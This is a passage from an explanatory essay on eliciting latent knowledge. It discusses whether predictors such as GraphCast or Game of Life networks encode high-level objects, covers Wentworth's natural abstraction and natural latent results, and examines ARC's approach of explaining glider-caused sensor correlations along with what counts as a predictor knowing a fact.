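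They doubt that this is enough. The human simulator also describes how people think, so it saves just as much on the part of the predictor that models people. The translator's advantage would have to come from the rest of the predictor, such as what it stores about how diamonds are built. They add that a predictor might start from simpler conditions from which people evolve, although simulating evolution atom by atom would take far more computation. They consider the question unsettled.

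### Where local simulation is plausible

A network is much more likely to be a pure micro-level simulator when it receives the complete state and predicts one short step, because summarizing the state would not improve the prediction. Some designs, such as the particle simulators and the smallest Life networks, also have little capacity to compute anything beyond the micro-level update.

A network may still form high-level summaries of the state when it has a complete state and a short prediction horizon. GraphCast has both, and its activations contain features that follow cyclones, but it isn't clear whether the forecast uses those features as representations of cyclones.

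The "micro" level in these networks is also much closer to human concepts than atoms are. A particle of simulated water represents a small volume of water, and each of GraphCast's grid values is an average over many cubic kilometres of air. An ordinary tracking program can translate wind and pressure values into storms. The thought experiment requires a much longer translation because the gap between atoms and a diamond is far larger.

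Engineers could still put a local simulator inside a SmartVault. One network might turn camera footage into the positions of many thousands of particles, a simulator would move them, and another network would draw the resulting video. The simulator might have no variable for the diamond. But the first network would have to guess the positions of particles at the back of the diamond, which no camera sees, and it could hardly do this without using information about the shapes of objects. If so, researchers would need to look for a representation of the diamond in the first network.

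### Fine detail here, summaries there

A predictor can use more than one kind of description. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sorts the internal states of world models by their purpose. Its categories include belief states, which handle what the model can't observe, and structured simulator states, which track persistent entities. These roles overlap, so one network can have several.

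In the Game of Life, a sensible mixture of high-level and micro-level simulation would keep a list of gliders while they cross empty space. When two gliders came close together, it would write out their cells, run the rules until the debris settled, and add any surviving gliders to the list. This would save a lot of computation where nothing is colliding and still predict collisions correctly.

Mixtures could be harder for a reporter than either extreme. Suppose there are four gliders, two in open space and two about to collide. A reporter that reads only the list would answer "two". If collisions were rare in training, that reporter would almost always have been right, so it would have had no training pressure to learn the second description. Its errors would occur mostly in unusual situations, such as an ingenious theft.

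GraphCast's leading cyclone feature fits young and dying storms poorly. The network may represent a mature cyclone as a distinct object and a weak one only as wind and pressure. It is equally possible that other features represent weak storms.

### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that we should normally expect a learned predictor to use summaries. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as *Abstractions are not Natural* states it, is that the world has compact summaries that are useful for prediction, and that a wide variety of minds and learning systems should converge on them. If the concept of a diamond is one of these summaries, people should be able to find it in a predictor. Wentworth accepts that a system could instead simulate everything at the quantum level, but it would need exponentially more computation or data.

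Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a related result about when one system's concepts must translate into another's. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observed parts of the world, and let Λ be a variable that a person uses to explain them. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)
H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

The first condition, mediation, means that once Λ is known, knowing one part doesn't help predict the other. The second, redundancy, means that Λ can be worked out from either part alone. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. It can be determined from either of two well-separated regions, and once it is known, the molecules in one region give no further information about those in the other. The bias of a die mediates between two rolls but isn't redundant, because a single roll gives little information about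 the bias.

Suppose a predictor makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ as the person, and its internal variable also mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Λ is a natural latent, the predictor's variable must determine it, because anything X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through that variable, and they share Λ. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell prove that no weaker condition on Λ would guarantee that the predictor's variable determines it, because the predictor could use X₁ itself as its variable.

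A glider nearly meets the conditions if X₁ is a patch of a sparse grid and X₂ is a distant patch when the glider would arrive. Either patch shows whether there is a glider and what stage it has reached, and the remaining cells in the two patches are nearly unrelated. But if X₁ and X₂ are single-cell sensors, the guarantee can fail. In ARC's example, B follows A on schedule only one time in ten, so A's firing doesn't establish whether a glider is on its way.

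For ELK, the more serious limitation is that the theorem puts no bound on how complicated the translation can be. The theorem rules out predictors whose state leaves a natural concept undetermined. A Life predictor that tracks every cell already determines every glider, so it satisfies the theorem without having a separate variable for gliders. The translation could still be as long as the one in the ELK report's appendix. Wentworth needs the argument about the resources a predictor uses to show that a network would encode the glider separately.

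Wentworth has also sketched how to apply natural abstractions to the SmartVault by calculating summaries from the predictor's probabilities for different videos, without first finding variables in its activations. Many frames share information about the diamond's appearance, so if it has a tiny scratch, all of them should show it. When a plan puts a screen in front of the camera, the image of the diamond on the screen may lack the scratch or vary independently of it, and the calculation would then treat the image as a different object.

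This could work even on a predictor with no diamond variable, but it has large gaps. A perfect copy on the screen would reproduce the scratch. The calculation also produces one summary that mixes the diamond with the wall and the lighting, and Wentworth didn't yet have a way to separate them. And an efficient predictor might never compute what happens behind the screen, in which case its predictions of the video wouldn't directly contain the answer.

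*Abstractions are not Natural* raises the objection that the abstractions a system forms depend on its sensors. In the robot finger experiments, the variables that could be read from the network also depended on which sensor readings it had to predict. LeWorldModel is another difficult case, because probes could barely read a cube's rotation from the network even though the rotation is visible in frame after frame.

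Another objection is that there are too many natural abstractions, so a predictor might use ones that people don't. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees, and that a concept is more natural when efficient learning algorithms favour it more strongly. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test and leaves open whether "the real diamond, as opposed to a perfect fake" is natural enough for a predictor trained on video to form.

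### Finding gliders without a glider variable

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that doesn't require the predictor to encode the object separately. The model in the sensor example has no variable for gliders, but something in its computation must produce the excess of cases in which sensor B fires 100 steps after sensor A. ARC proposes to search for the reason for that excess.

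The search starts with the simplest estimate, which treats all cells as independent. If 10% of cells are alive at the start, the estimate is about 5% after one step and 0.75% after two, then falls rapidly towards zero. Real grids keep far more live cells, because neighbouring cells are correlated and some clusters settle into stable debris. More importantly, the estimate treats the sensors as independent, so it puts the rate of paired firings at 0.0001%, while the true rate is 0.01%.

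A better estimate adds one chain of events:

1. The random starting grid contains the five cells of a glider. The probability of this is about 0.004% per cell.
2. The cells in the glider's path are empty, so nothing stops it.
3. If the glider is on the right diagonal, the rules carry it through sensor A and then, 100 steps later, through sensor B.

This puts the rate at about 0.004%. The estimate is still less than half the true rate, partly because it leaves out gliders that form later, but it is 40 times the rate for independent sensors. The scientists could now tell whether a glider caused any new pair of firings by checking whether the first two events happened in that run of the model. If they didn't, the pair was a coincidence or had some other cause.

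The search found the glider's five cells without being given a description of a glider, because those cells explain a pattern in the sensor readings that the scientists had already noticed. This way of choosing a reporter differs from looking for the shortest or fastest one that agrees with people. It doesn't make the translation shorter, though, because an explanation that involves a spaceship of 10,000 cells may still have to specify all of them.

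The method would also apply to a predictor that has an object variable. The explanation for the paired firings would then involve that variable instead of five cells. ARC therefore thinks the same arguments would work on mixed models, including ones that treat a strawberry as a basic object rather than a set of atoms.

### What ARC has not solved

The example is simple enough for a person to understand the explanation. For a network with trillions of parameters, a program would have to find the explanation and then decide whether it covers a new case. ARC is tentatively optimistic about the second task but has no general method for it. Several other difficulties appear even in the Game of Life.

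Paired firings can have more than one cause. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the excess and acorns, small patterns that grow for thousands of steps, account for the rest. If the explanation includes both, the method would wrongly accept an acorn as a glider. To avoid this, ARC would look for any explanation that covers at least 99.9% of the excess in training but doesn't cover the new case. An explanation without acorns meets that threshold, so the method would flag an acorn as possibly not a glider.

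But the same test also flags real gliders with an unusual origin, such as those from a glider gun, a pattern that emits a stream of gliders. If training included only gliders from random starting grids, the explanation would depend on that origin, and gliders from a gun wouldn't fit it. The scientists would then have an anomaly detector instead of the glider detector they wanted. ARC regards this as potentially serious, because detecting anomalies would be useful but would not solve ELK.

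One possible answer is to look for the latest common cause of the two firings. The explanation would have to cover the excess in training and the firings of both A and B in the new case. With a glider gun, any explanation of why B fired has to include a glider that passed through A and met no debris, which is also why the firings are linked. If one glider passed through A and a different one through B, the two firings would have separate explanations, and the method would flag the pair. However, a correlation is a property of many cases, and ARC isn't sure what it means to explain one in a single case.

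Explanations can also be artificially narrow. Every new run of the model has some property that was rare in training, such as a particular combination of distant cells being alive. The scientists could restrict the glider explanation to runs without that property. The restricted explanation would still cover nearly all of the training data but not the new run, so the method would flag every new run as anomalous. ARC hopes to prevent this by ignoring restrictions that the explanation never uses, or by starting from one explanation and only allowing parts of it to be removed, but it has not shown that either would work.

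Even if all this succeeded, the result would sometimes differ from ordinary usage. An atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry would not count as a strawberry, because its colour, seeds and flavour would not occur together for the usual reason. ARC considers this the right answer. A SmartVault's owner might well agree about a copy of a diamond, since the vault is meant to keep the original.

### When a predictor knows something

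ELK assumes that the predictor knows things it doesn't report, so it matters what counts as knowing. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition, but they list signs that together would be strong evidence that a predictor knows a fact. The fact should concern something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand, the best prediction should depend on it, and the predictor's output should get a much lower loss given the fact than it would if the fact were otherwise. Christiano has since said more simply that a model knows the value of X if it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss. He accepts that this is imprecise but thinks it is good enough while every proposal still fails in obvious cases.

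By this standard, a usable encoding isn't enough, because a network may use it for one purpose and not for another. One of Tan and colleagues' networks encoded drag in a readable form, and the encoding lowered the loss on an extra training target. But it didn't improve the network's forecasts for sliding objects, which got the effect of drag backwards.

Failing to find an encoding of a variable also doesn't show that a network lacks information about it. Another of those networks had no detected encoding of drag, but its forecasts still accounted for drag, apparently by extrapolating from an object's recent slowing. This substitute was available only when the network had recent slowing to extrapolate from.

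A pure micro-level simulator would contain information about any glider that affects its predictions. If a glider is on its way to sensor B, the simulator predicts that B will fire, and it would predict something else if the glider's five cells were absent. ELK remains a problem for such a predictor because there is no single place to read this information from. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields. Asked whether a chair is the one that was there a minute ago, it should answer "yes", even if it has no concept of a lasting object. If someone had secretly swapped in an identical chair, the history of the fields would be different, and "yes, nothing has happened to it" would be plainly wrong.

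In other cases there may be nothing to elicit. Suppose a plan lets a thief swap the diamond for a perfect replica. One predictor models the theft, while another uses the rule of thumb that pedestals keep looking the same. Both correctly predict the same footage, but only the first represents the theft. Researchers could tell them apart by changing the plan so that the thief arrives without a replica. The first predictor would then predict an empty pedestal, while the second would still predict a diamond. No reporter could extract the theft from the second predictor, because its computation doesn't represent it.

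Defining knowledge by what lowers the loss may also limit how complex an honest reporter has to be. Christiano hopes that if a fact counts as known only when the predictor uses it, the reporter's complexity need not greatly exceed the predictor's plus an amount that depends on the human model. The reporter could still be very large, since one with 0.1% as many parameters as a trillion-parameter predictor would have a billion.
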